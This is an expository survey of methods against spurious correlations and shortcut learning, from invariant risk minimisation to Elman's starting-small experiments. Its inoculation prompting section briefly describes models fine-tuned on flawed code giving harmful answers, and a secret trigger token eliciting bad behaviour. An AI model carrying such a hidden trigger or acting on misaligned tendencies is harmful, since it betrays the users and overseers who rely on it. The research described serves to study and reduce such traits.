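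Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, state the general condition for models of this kind. Let d be the number of feature dimensions, of which k are core, and let μₑ list the strengths of the spurious features in environment e. They form the matrix

F = sum over pairs of environments of (μₑ − μₑ′)(μₑ − μₑ′)ᵀ

The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the environments differ. If it equals d − k, the number of spurious dimensions, the data identify the core features, apart from exceptional cases in which effects cancel exactly. Reaching that rank takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Fewer environments can be enough to identify the core features if the spurious features vary in a more restricted way, but if the strengths are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify them.

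The threshold matches an earlier result about IRM. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved that when the data mix the features linearly, the solution with the lowest IRM objective uses only core features if and only if the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions. With fewer environments, that solution uses spurious features and has a lower loss than the core rule. Photographs could contain hundreds of spurious features, while a project may have data from only three hospitals, so this requirement is hard to meet.

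The amount of data also matters. Zhou and colleagues measure the diversity of the environments by γ, roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature when the core features are held fixed. If the environments differ sufficiently in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each is about

constant × k(d − k) / (number of environments × γ²)

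With fewer than half this many samples, no method can guarantee a small error. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, so a few very different hospitals can be more useful than many similar ones. In simulations, the share of core features that a method identified rose from 20 to 100 per cent when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70 to 100 per cent when the sample grew from 200 to 2,000.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74 per cent with low diversity to 86 per cent with high diversity, but ordinary training's rose more, from 68 to 84 per cent. The high-diversity condition also removed the bias that the environments shared, which would help any method.

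Zhou and colleagues also show that a problem may be impractical to solve even with enough data. They construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm that solved them could also be used to solve another problem that they assume to be hard. The result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that typical datasets are this difficult.

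Rosenfeld and colleagues found a more serious problem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They constructed a model that uses only core features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Almost all the training data fall in the region where it uses only core features, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all the data fall outside that region, and if the spurious correlations reverse there, the model can be wrong more than 97 per cent of the time. The proof shows that the penalty does not rule out such a model, but it does not show that training would find one. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible inputs would rule it out, but then ordinary training should work about as well.

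### Ordinary training as a competitor

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods that use environment labels, but had tested them under different conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, which trains models on all but one of a dataset's environments and tests them on the remaining one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets, put the same effort into tuning each method, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

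When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy and IRM 66.0. The best method, CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments, averaged 67.2. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets they compared. They attribute this to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images).

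Results on Coloured MNIST depend heavily on the choice of settings. The figures below are averages over all three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
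| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could look at the test environment, which IRM was supposed to handle without having seen it. JTT and LfF had the same problem with their validation sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

DomainBed's average results are weaker evidence against the idea of invariance than they seem. In most of its datasets, the environments are places or styles, such as photographs and cartoons. The images look different across environments, but the relationship between a feature and the label probably stays the same, and IRM needs that relationship to change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wonder why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons.

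Figures published in 2024 changed the overall results only a little. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary training with CORAL on five DomainBed datasets. On four of them, CORAL's average accuracy was between 0.1 points lower and 2.3 points higher than that of ordinary training. On the fifth, DomainNet, CORAL reached 42.0 per cent and ordinary training 31.7 per cent, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier got 41.2 per cent on that dataset with ordinary training. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still wrote that methods based on invariance help in some cases but not in others.

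### Inferring the environments

Many datasets come without a record of their sources, and several methods are designed to reconstruct the environments from the pooled examples. Lin and colleagues proved that no method can work on every such dataset, so each method needs an additional assumption.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which did well on Lin and colleagues' shape process and badly on their colour process, assumes that an ordinarily trained model relies on the spurious feature. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, describe three steps:

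1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on those environments, with IRM or group DRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, the most damaging division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then matches the label in 100 per cent of one environment and 0 per cent of the other, compared with 80 and 90 per cent in the true environments. On Coloured MNIST, EIIL scored 68.4 per cent in the test environment, slightly above IRM's 65.5 per cent with the true environments. On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for group DRO with true group labels. A partly trained reference model worked better on Waterbirds, probably because networks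 rely most on the background early in training.

Creager and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They reduced the share of flipped labels in Coloured MNIST, which makes shape a better predictor. Below about 10 per cent, ordinary training learned shape and did well. EIIL failed because it now divided the images by whether their shape matched the label. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that used only colour, EIIL did well at every level of label noise. The method therefore works if someone can supply a reference model that relies on the spurious feature.

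Pezeshki and colleagues propose cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which is meant to produce a model with that fault reliably. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, the method may replace that example's label with the mistaken answer, which the other network then learns from. For two classes, the probability of replacement is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence in the mistake, so it is zero at 50 per cent confidence and 0.9 at 95 per cent. Each network thus reinforces the other's reliance on whatever both learned first. After training, every example that either network misclassifies goes into one environment, and the rest go into a second.

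XRM also selects the settings that replace the most labels, so it needs no group labels even for validation. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 88.1 per cent on the worst group with XRM's environments, against 86.5 with human labels and 67.3 with only class labels. Results on CelebA were similar. But the inferred environments did not work well with every method. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, subsampling scored 44.6 per cent with them and 71.1 with human labels.

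XRM assumes that the unwanted feature is the one networks learn faster. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Coloured MNIST. In each, one feature is invariant, and the other's correlation with the label reverses in the test environment.

| Invariant feature | How often it matches the label | How often the other feature matches in training | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO |
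|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM does better than ordinary training when the designers want the model to use shape, which is harder to learn, and worse when they want it to use colour. The strength of the correlations does not determine which method is better. The first and fourth versions are the shape and colour processes, which cannot be told apart once their data are pooled, and the same is true of the second and third. The designers therefore have to choose between the two methods from what they know about the task.

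Lin and colleagues would rather use a cheap extra fact about each example, such as its time or place. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments using only this auxiliary variable. It looks for the division in which the model's features are least stable, while the model learns features that remain stable in spite of it. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if the variable meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is broken:

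- Once the invariant features are known, the variable adds no information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the variable changes that feature's relation to the label.

The first condition excludes anything that directly causes the label or results from it. EIIL violates this condition because it can assign each example to an environment separately, and so can sort examples by label. Checking the conditions requires knowing how the data arose, but it doesn't require naming the spurious feature.

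In one test, models predicted the price of a house relative to others of the same age. They were trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on later ones. ZIN, with the year of construction as its auxiliary variable, had a worst error of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 0.68 for IRM with ten-year environments. In another test, models detected smiles in CelebA portraits, where smiling correlated with gender. When ZIN was given one other attribute of each portrait, its worst-case accuracy was about 48 per cent, no better than ordinary training. With seven attributes, including youth and eyeglasses, it reached 67 per cent, while IRM reached 75 per cent using gender itself. An auxiliary variable helps only if it is related to the spurious feature, and seven attributes are more likely than one to include one related to gender.

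A third test classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out. Using location as the auxiliary variable raised accuracy in Africa from 58.3 to 66.1 per cent. Using climate raised it only to 62.5, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps predict what grows in a place. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, scored 64.8.

The same problem arises with graph data, such as molecules, where the invariant feature is a part of the graph. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) examines methods that create new environments by recombining parts of the training graphs. Suppose the invariant part matches the label 75 per cent of the time and the spurious part 85 per cent. If a method confuses the two, the spurious part still matches the label 85 per cent of the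 time in the new graphs, but the invariant part matches it only 50 per cent of the time, which is chance, so the extra data make the problem worse.

Inferring environments can also fail, for the reason Lin and colleagues gave. In one example, the core part matches the label 80 per cent of the time in both environments, while the spurious part matches it 90 per cent of the time in one and 70 per cent in the other. Once the data are pooled, both parts match the label equally often. In experiments, two methods that infer environments for graphs did worse than ordinary training.

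Chen and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The relation between each spurious part and the label must differ between at least two training environments, and the same part, core or spurious, must be the better predictor in every environment. Both of Lin and colleagues' digit datasets satisfy the second assumption, because colour is the better predictor in every environment of each. One therefore still cannot tell from the pooled data whether colour is the core feature, although Chen and colleagues argue that the assumption resolves this case. Their method fills the gap with an assistant model that must be sensitive to changes of environment, which again means relying on the part the designers do not want.

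## Telling a model directly which features to use

A designer who already knows that the lake or the metal token is the problem can mark it in the training images, edit it out, or switch off the part of the network that responds to it. There is no need to compare environments to find it. These methods all require someone to name a feature, but they differ in how much a person has to name and in what happens to the features nobody named.

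### Marking the wrong pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the parts of each input that should not affect the answer. Training then minimises

cross-entropy loss + λ₁ × (sum of squared gradients at the marked pixels) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The gradient here is the rate at which the sum of the classes' log probabilities changes as a marked pixel gets brighter. It is zero if the pixel has no effect. The penalty leaves the marked pixels in the image because experts may mark pixels imprecisely.

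In one experiment, each image of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network was 99.6 per cent accurate on the training set and 55 per cent accurate on the test set. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares in the training images, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

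Researchers did not always need to mark every image. In a toy dataset that two rules fitted perfectly, networks consistently learned the rule about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5 per cent of the dataset, made them learn the other rule. Marking 50 images was enough if every training batch included some of them.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ when the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training set. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy loss. This method requires no group labels.

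They also tried a method that didn't need an expert to mark bad pixels in advance. They trained a series of networks, penalising each one for using the pixels that had most affected the predictions of earlier networks, and an expert could then choose among the results. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy, though some of the last ones went back to using the squares. This method makes the expert's job easier because recognising a bad rule takes less foresight than listing bad pixels.

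Marks work well for a square in a corner, but they don't help with a blur over the whole image, or with texture and shape, which occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender compared two newer methods that do not depend on location. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a direction in the network's internal representation that stands for the unwanted feature, but it needs group labels. Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes small changes to an image that flip the network's answer, and adds the changed images to the training set. It improved results most consistently in their tests and was the only method they compared that needed no group labels, though each changed image still needs a correct label.

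### Editing the examples

Editing the data by hand is another way to tell a model what matters. In counterfactual augmentation, people change an example just enough to change its label. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man plays a guitar on stage", but an editor might change "plays" to "carries" so that it no longer follows. The sentence about making music then appears with two different labels, so its words alone no longer indicate the label.

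*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes edits of this kind to about 1,670 sentence pairs from SNLI. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 69 per cent when trained on ordinary SNLI data and 44 per cent when retrained on the original and edited pairs together. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models given both sentences.

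| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Edited test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 49.6 |
| 8,300 original and edited | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 64.3 |

With the same number of training examples, editing gained almost 12 points on the edited test pairs and lost four on the original ones. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so they favour models trained on edits. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a fairer comparison, using text from other sources and specially designed hard examples. On these tests, training on edited pairs was no better than training on the same number of ordinary new pairs, and it sometimes made models less robust. If an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, paying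 for edits as training data has no obvious benefit, though the paper still recommends them for testing.

One possible reason is that small edits tend to be simplistic, as Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They had a language model write counterfactuals that changed more of the text, and in some settings these improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-made edits did.

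### Why removing a feature can lower accuracy

Designers can also delete the unwanted feature, such as by masking the names of religions in the comments given to a toxicity detector. This often lowers accuracy, because the core features may be too noisy to predict the target alone, as in a blurred photograph, or the deletion may damage them. Khani and Liang (2020) found a third reason in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. It applies even when the core features determine the target exactly and the deletion is perfect.

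Suppose that there are three core features, a, b and c, and one spurious feature, s:

target = 2a + 2b + 2c

s = a + 2b − 2c

The only training example has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, so the target is 2 and s is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. That is the rule 2a if the model doesn't use s, with a sum of 4, and a + s if it does, with a sum of 2. The table compares the two rules on new inputs.

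| New input | Target | Without s: 2a | With s: a + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The training example contains no information about b or c. The rule without s gives them no weight, while a + s equals 2a + 2b − 2c, which happens to be right about b but is wrong about c. Removing s therefore makes predictions worse for inputs where b varies and better for inputs where c varies. Khani and Liang prove that removing s is not guaranteed to help even when the data are balanced so that s and the target are independent in both the training and test sets.

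They saw the same unevenness when a network predicted whether people in CelebA portraits wore lipstick. The network received each portrait together with a number showing whether the person wore earrings, which are correlated with lipstick. According to a summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog, removing this number lowered average accuracy by only one point, from 82 to 81 per cent. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither and rose for people who wore only one of the two. When the network kept the number, making it unreliable by swapping its values at test time lowered accuracy by about 17 points.

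This kind of loss comes from gaps in the training data, so more varied examples can reduce it. Khani and Liang also used the full model to label new examples, then trained a second model on those examples and required it to give the same answer whatever the value of s. The second model was about as accurate as the full model but did not depend on s.

### Balancing against every correlation

Dataset builders sometimes try to prevent shortcuts in general by discarding the examples that are easy for an existing model. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race, in which larger models keep learning subtler correlations. Accuracy rose from 59 to 86 per cent on SWAG, a common-sense test built this way, and from 47 to 93 per cent on its successor, HellaSWAG. These gains alone do not prove that the models learned subtler correlations, because the models may instead have become better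 at the task.

Their toy example is more persuasive. The training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent that, the designers would have to balance pairs of words too, by adding each phrase again with the opposite label. The model could then learn nothing, because every phrase would have both labels.

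Complete balance would also remove the useful defaults that Schwartz and Stanovsky defend, such as naming the current president. They also suggest that models abstain or ask a question when the context is insufficient, which is slightly at odds with defending defaults.

The argument rules out only the most ambitious kind of balancing. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that removing some correlations improves generalisation, and they leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation while preserving enough to learn from. In practice, somebody has to choose which correlations to remove. Joshi and colleagues' distinction helps with this choice because it separates film titles, which are irrelevant to sentiment, from phrases like "very good", which are relevant.

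### Choosing concepts inside the network

People find it easier to judge concepts, such as wing colour, than pixels or word counts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, then predicts the target from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports an experiment in which each bird species had its own kind of background during training, but the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. A standard network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images, while the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2 per cent. Several species share a wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, which weakened its correlation with any one of them.

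An error of 48 per cent is still high compared with the roughly 20 per cent of a similar bottleneck model on ordinary bird photographs, so the backgrounds probably still affected the predicted concepts. The method also needs a lot of labelling. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs annotated for 312 attributes, or about 3.7 million judgements. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), researchers usually keep 112 of the attributes and give every bird of a species the same labels, chosen by majority vote.

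Software can now find and name the concepts, leaving people to sort them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) sorted only the five most important concepts for each class of a Waterbirds dataset into bird and non-bird concepts. But deleting the unwanted concepts may not be enough. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that deleting background concepts without retraining raised accuracy for landbirds on water by 39.7 points but lowered it for waterbirds on water by 53.2 points. A model retrained on the bird concepts alone was robust.

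People can also edit a network that had no list of concepts when it was trained. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces a method called SHIFT for classifiers built on language models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once:

1. Find the internal features that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
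2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The test used short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The researchers examined 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant. The table gives percentage accuracy on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

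| Classifier | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

Reweighting could not have done this, because the training set contained no exceptions to give more weight. The missing information came from people who knew the task was about professions. They only had to recognise features related to gender, without listing them beforehand.

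The people judging the features had to be able to understand them. The researchers found individual neurons so hard to interpret that they gave up judging them. Removing the 55 neurons most responsible for the model's use of gender, chosen with the help of balanced labels, brought worst-group accuracy to only 41.5 per cent. The language model was also very small, with 70 million parameters. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a faster alternative that needs fewer features, but people still pick out the gender-related ones by hand.

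SHIFT edits a classifier after training. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which instead removes directions from a language model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model cannot rely on them as it learns. Someone still has to decide which directions to remove.

### Describing the unwanted trait in a prompt

With language models, designers can name the unwanted feature in ordinary words during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then use the model without that instruction.

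In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French. In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the same instruction to these examples, the model later answered in English and often still used capitals, though it learned the capitals less well than without the instruction.

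Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the designers choose which feature receives a weaker gradient.

The instruction has to describe the trait. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Instructions that mentioned flawed code or malice reduced this effect, but a similarly worded instruction that left out both did not. The description can be fairly vague. When a secret marker in the user's message triggered the bad behaviour, an instruction that referred only to "an unusual token" still worked.

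The trait does not disappear completely, since other instructions could still bring out harmful behaviour in the treated models. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that the instructions often fail to elicit the trait before training, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests. The researchers had to write ten versions of one instruction to find a good one. Instructions that elicit a trait more strongly tend to suppress it better, so the method is least useful for traits a model cannot show on request.

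### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments had one unwanted feature, and the researchers knew what it was. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two unwanted features. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the average when one or both of these features are misleading.

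| Training method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Labelling one shortcut more than doubled the loss from the other. Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. The network learned the background first and the object soon after, so JTT reduced reliance on one or the other depending on whether its first network trained for one or two passes through the data.

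In Khani and Liang's linear model, removing one spurious feature can increase the weight on another. Suppose a core feature and two spurious features all equal 1 in the only training example, and the target is 2. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each. If the designers remove one spurious feature, the weight on the other rises to 1.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a second explanation, in which the weights do not have to change. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength, and the model is right if the features that point to the correct answer outweigh the rest. Suppose the core features have a strength of 1.5, and the background and the object have strengths of 2 each. For a car with a misleading object and an ordinary background, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, so the model is right. If the model stops using the background, which had been compensating for the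 object, the total becomes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and the model is wrong.

When both features are misleading, the total improves from −2.5 to −0.5. In this model, covering another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Making the network ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent.

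The model also implies that designers don't have to name every shortcut, as long as the core features outweigh all the remaining shortcuts combined. With a core strength of 3 in the example above, removing either shortcut would be enough. But designers can't add up the strengths of shortcuts they don't know about, and the remaining ones can be strong. In an experiment with eight planted shortcuts, dealing with four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

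Unknown shortcuts turn up even in heavily studied data. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent. A standard method for reducing a model's reliance on texture slightly increased its reliance on the watermark, which nobody could have measured before finding the watermark. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes the general point that tests for known shortcuts cannot confirm that a model uses meaningful features.

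Li and colleagues' own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, such as a changed background, and combines the layers' predictions according to which change each new image seems to contain. On UrbanCars it cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but someone has to list the kinds of shortcut first. *MiMu* (2025), which also handles several shortcuts at once, leaves unknown shortcuts and the interactions between known ones as open problems. Some features, like the faint patterns in adversarial examples, have no name and so may never be listed.

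### Letting a model propose the shortcuts

Alavi tried to automate the list. The method, MD-PEEL, starts from an ordinarily trained network:

1. Collect the images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, and the ones it gets right with most confidence.
2. Have a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, caption the two sets. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as a watery background, and discards any that describe the object itself.
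3. Edit images to add or remove each suspected feature, and keep the hypotheses whose edits change the network's output more than comparable harmless edits do.
4. Check a sample of the edits for damage to the object, and retrain on the edits that pass.

This process identified the background in Waterbirds, both shortcuts in UrbanCars and gender in CelebA as spurious features. Correcting the reliance on them was harder, as the worst-group accuracies (in per cent) show.

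| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| MD-PEEL, ready-made edits | 93.5 | 94.1 | not available |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

The best results depend on ready-made edits, such as exact background swaps, which were available because researchers assembled these images from parts. The language model only had to choose the right edits. When software generated the edits, 14 to 43 per cent of those that passed the automatic check actually changed the background. On sentence pairs, the method found only stylistic features, and training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting did slightly better on HANS than training on the selected kinds.

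Mistaken edits can greatly reduce accuracy. When Alavi deliberately put the wrong type of bird into 5 per cent of the edited images without changing the labels, worst-group accuracy for a network trained to ignore only the background fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. A person or a sufficiently reliable model therefore has to check the edits.

When the language model discards hypotheses about the object in the second step, it also adds the information that the bird matters to the task and the background does not. Lin and colleagues proved that the pooled data cannot provide this information.

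## Guiding a learner by general means

Marking pixels, editing sentences and naming backgrounds all require knowledge of a particular task. Designers would save a lot of work if a general procedure, such as a better order of training examples or a preference for certain kinds of rule, led networks to the intended features in every task. Researchers in connectionism, the study of neural networks as models of the mind, were already arguing about this in the early 1990s. Unlike the bird classifiers, which learned a shortcut, their networks tended to memorise the training examples because no simple feature predicted the target well.

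### The date calculator

Some people with low general intelligence can name the weekday of almost any date. Dennis Norris tried to model this skill with a neural network, which he trained on a fifth of the dates in a fifty-year period. The network memorized those dates but could not work out the weekday of any others, however he varied the number of units and layers.

Norris then split the task into the steps of a known algorithm and gave each step its own network:

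1. Learn the weekdays of one base month, such as November 1957.
2. Learn how far the weekdays shift between that month and the other months of 1957.
3. Learn how far they shift from one year to another.

He trained the networks in this order and froze each one before training the next. The combined system was about 90 per cent accurate, and most of its errors involved leap years.

In *Representational Trajectories in Connectionist Learning*, the philosopher Andy Clark calls this result only mildly encouraging, because he judges a remedy by how much task-specific help it requires and Norris had built the solution into the design. Such a design would be a legitimate model of the mind if evolution had given people the same structure, which is implausible for calendars, or if ordinary development could produce it. As engineering, its drawback is that anyone who can list the three steps could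 write a short program to carry them out.

Norris believed that his network had learned so well only because of human assistance. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma disproved this in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, using a single network trained on a fifth of the dates between 1950 and 1999. With ordinary training and carefully tuned settings, the network got 28.8 per cent of new dates wrong, compared with 86 per cent for guessing. A somewhat larger network with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, roughly matched Norris's three networks. The researchers' own method, which did better still, sorts the hidden units' activity patterns into clusters during training and pulls each example's pattern towards the nearest cluster with the same label.

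Neither addition contains any information about months or years, so a general bias replaced the designer's analysis of the task. But the calendar is a favourable case, because the day, month and year all matter and the data contain no shortcut that would also work on new dates. The bias only had to prevent memorisation, whereas in Waterbirds it would also have to favour the bird over the background.

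### Starting small

Clark's other main example comes from *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), in which Elman tried to teach a network the grammar of a small artificial language. The network read a sentence one word at a time and predicted the next word. With each new word, it also received a copy of its hidden units' activity from the previous word, which gave it a short-term memory.

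Relative clauses made the task hard. In "the boys who the girl chases see the dog", the verb "see" has to agree with "boys", several words earlier. When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on the training sentences. It might correctly predict the plural "see" but wrongly predict "chase" directly after "girl".

Elman found two training schedules, each with five phases, that made the network succeed. One began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. The other used the full mixture throughout but limited the network's memory by resetting the copied activity to a neutral value every few words.

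| Phase | Graded training: simple sentences | Graded training: complex sentences | Limited memory: words between resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 6 or 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10,000 | No resets |

Each phase took five passes through the data, except that the network with limited memory needed 12 in the first phase. Both versions ended up predicting well, including on new kinds of sentence.

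Elman argues that a memory of three or four words can hold "cats chase dogs" but not a sentence with a long relative clause. Early training therefore teaches the network mainly from simple sentences and fragments, which are enough for it to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Those distinctions leave far fewer wrong solutions for it to find. A network that starts with the full language finds solutions that work often enough to persist but do not reflect the grammar.

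By Clark's standard, limiting the memory is the best of the three remedies. Norris had to know the algorithm, and graded training requires someone to sort the sentences by complexity. A limited memory does this sorting automatically. It still needs some human input, since Elman chose the schedule, but nothing in the schedule refers to verbs or clauses.

One limit Clark sees is that the early restriction has to divide the task into useful parts, which is partly a matter of luck. In Elman's language, short fragments happen to contain the basic rules. Clark mentions a suggestion by Newport, who studied how children learn languages, that natural languages may have evolved to suit children's limited memories; few other tasks have evolved to suit their learners.

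Elman himself gives an example in which starting small is disastrous. The XOR function has four cases:

| Inputs | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the fourth case is left out until late in training, the network usually learns "1 if either input is 1", which fits the other three, and then cannot adjust its weights to fit the fourth. The same problem can arise with Waterbirds, because most of the easiest images show birds against their usual background. When Dharmasiri and colleagues trained only on the easiest images, worst-group accuracy was about half what it was with random images.

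Clark's other limit is that a designer who uses a training sequence has to make sure early learning survives later learning. A network stores everything in the same weights, so training on new material can erase what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Norris avoided this by freezing each network. In Elman's second phase, 75 per cent of the sentences were still simple, so the network kept practising what it had learned earlier.

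### Starting with everything

Later experiments cast doubt on Elman's main result. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained networks of the same design on six versions of a similar language. Some networks began with the full language, in which 75 per cent of sentences were complex, and others worked up to it through simpler mixtures. Over 240 training runs, the graded sequence did not improve results for any version and usually made them worse.

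Elman's grammar had almost no semantics, so any noun could go with any verb of the right form. Rohde and Plaut added restrictions. For example, only people could walk something, and only dogs could be walked. In the more English-like versions, these restrictions also linked a noun to its relative clause. The advantage of starting with the full language grew as they applied the restrictions to more relative clauses.

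Rohde and Plaut did find one language in which starting small helped. Every sentence in it was complex, and the relative clauses had no connection with the main clause, not even agreement in number. The graded sequence lowered the error from 0.105 to 0.064. A network learning this language has to remember the subject of the sentence across words that carry no information about it. This is rarely necessary in English.

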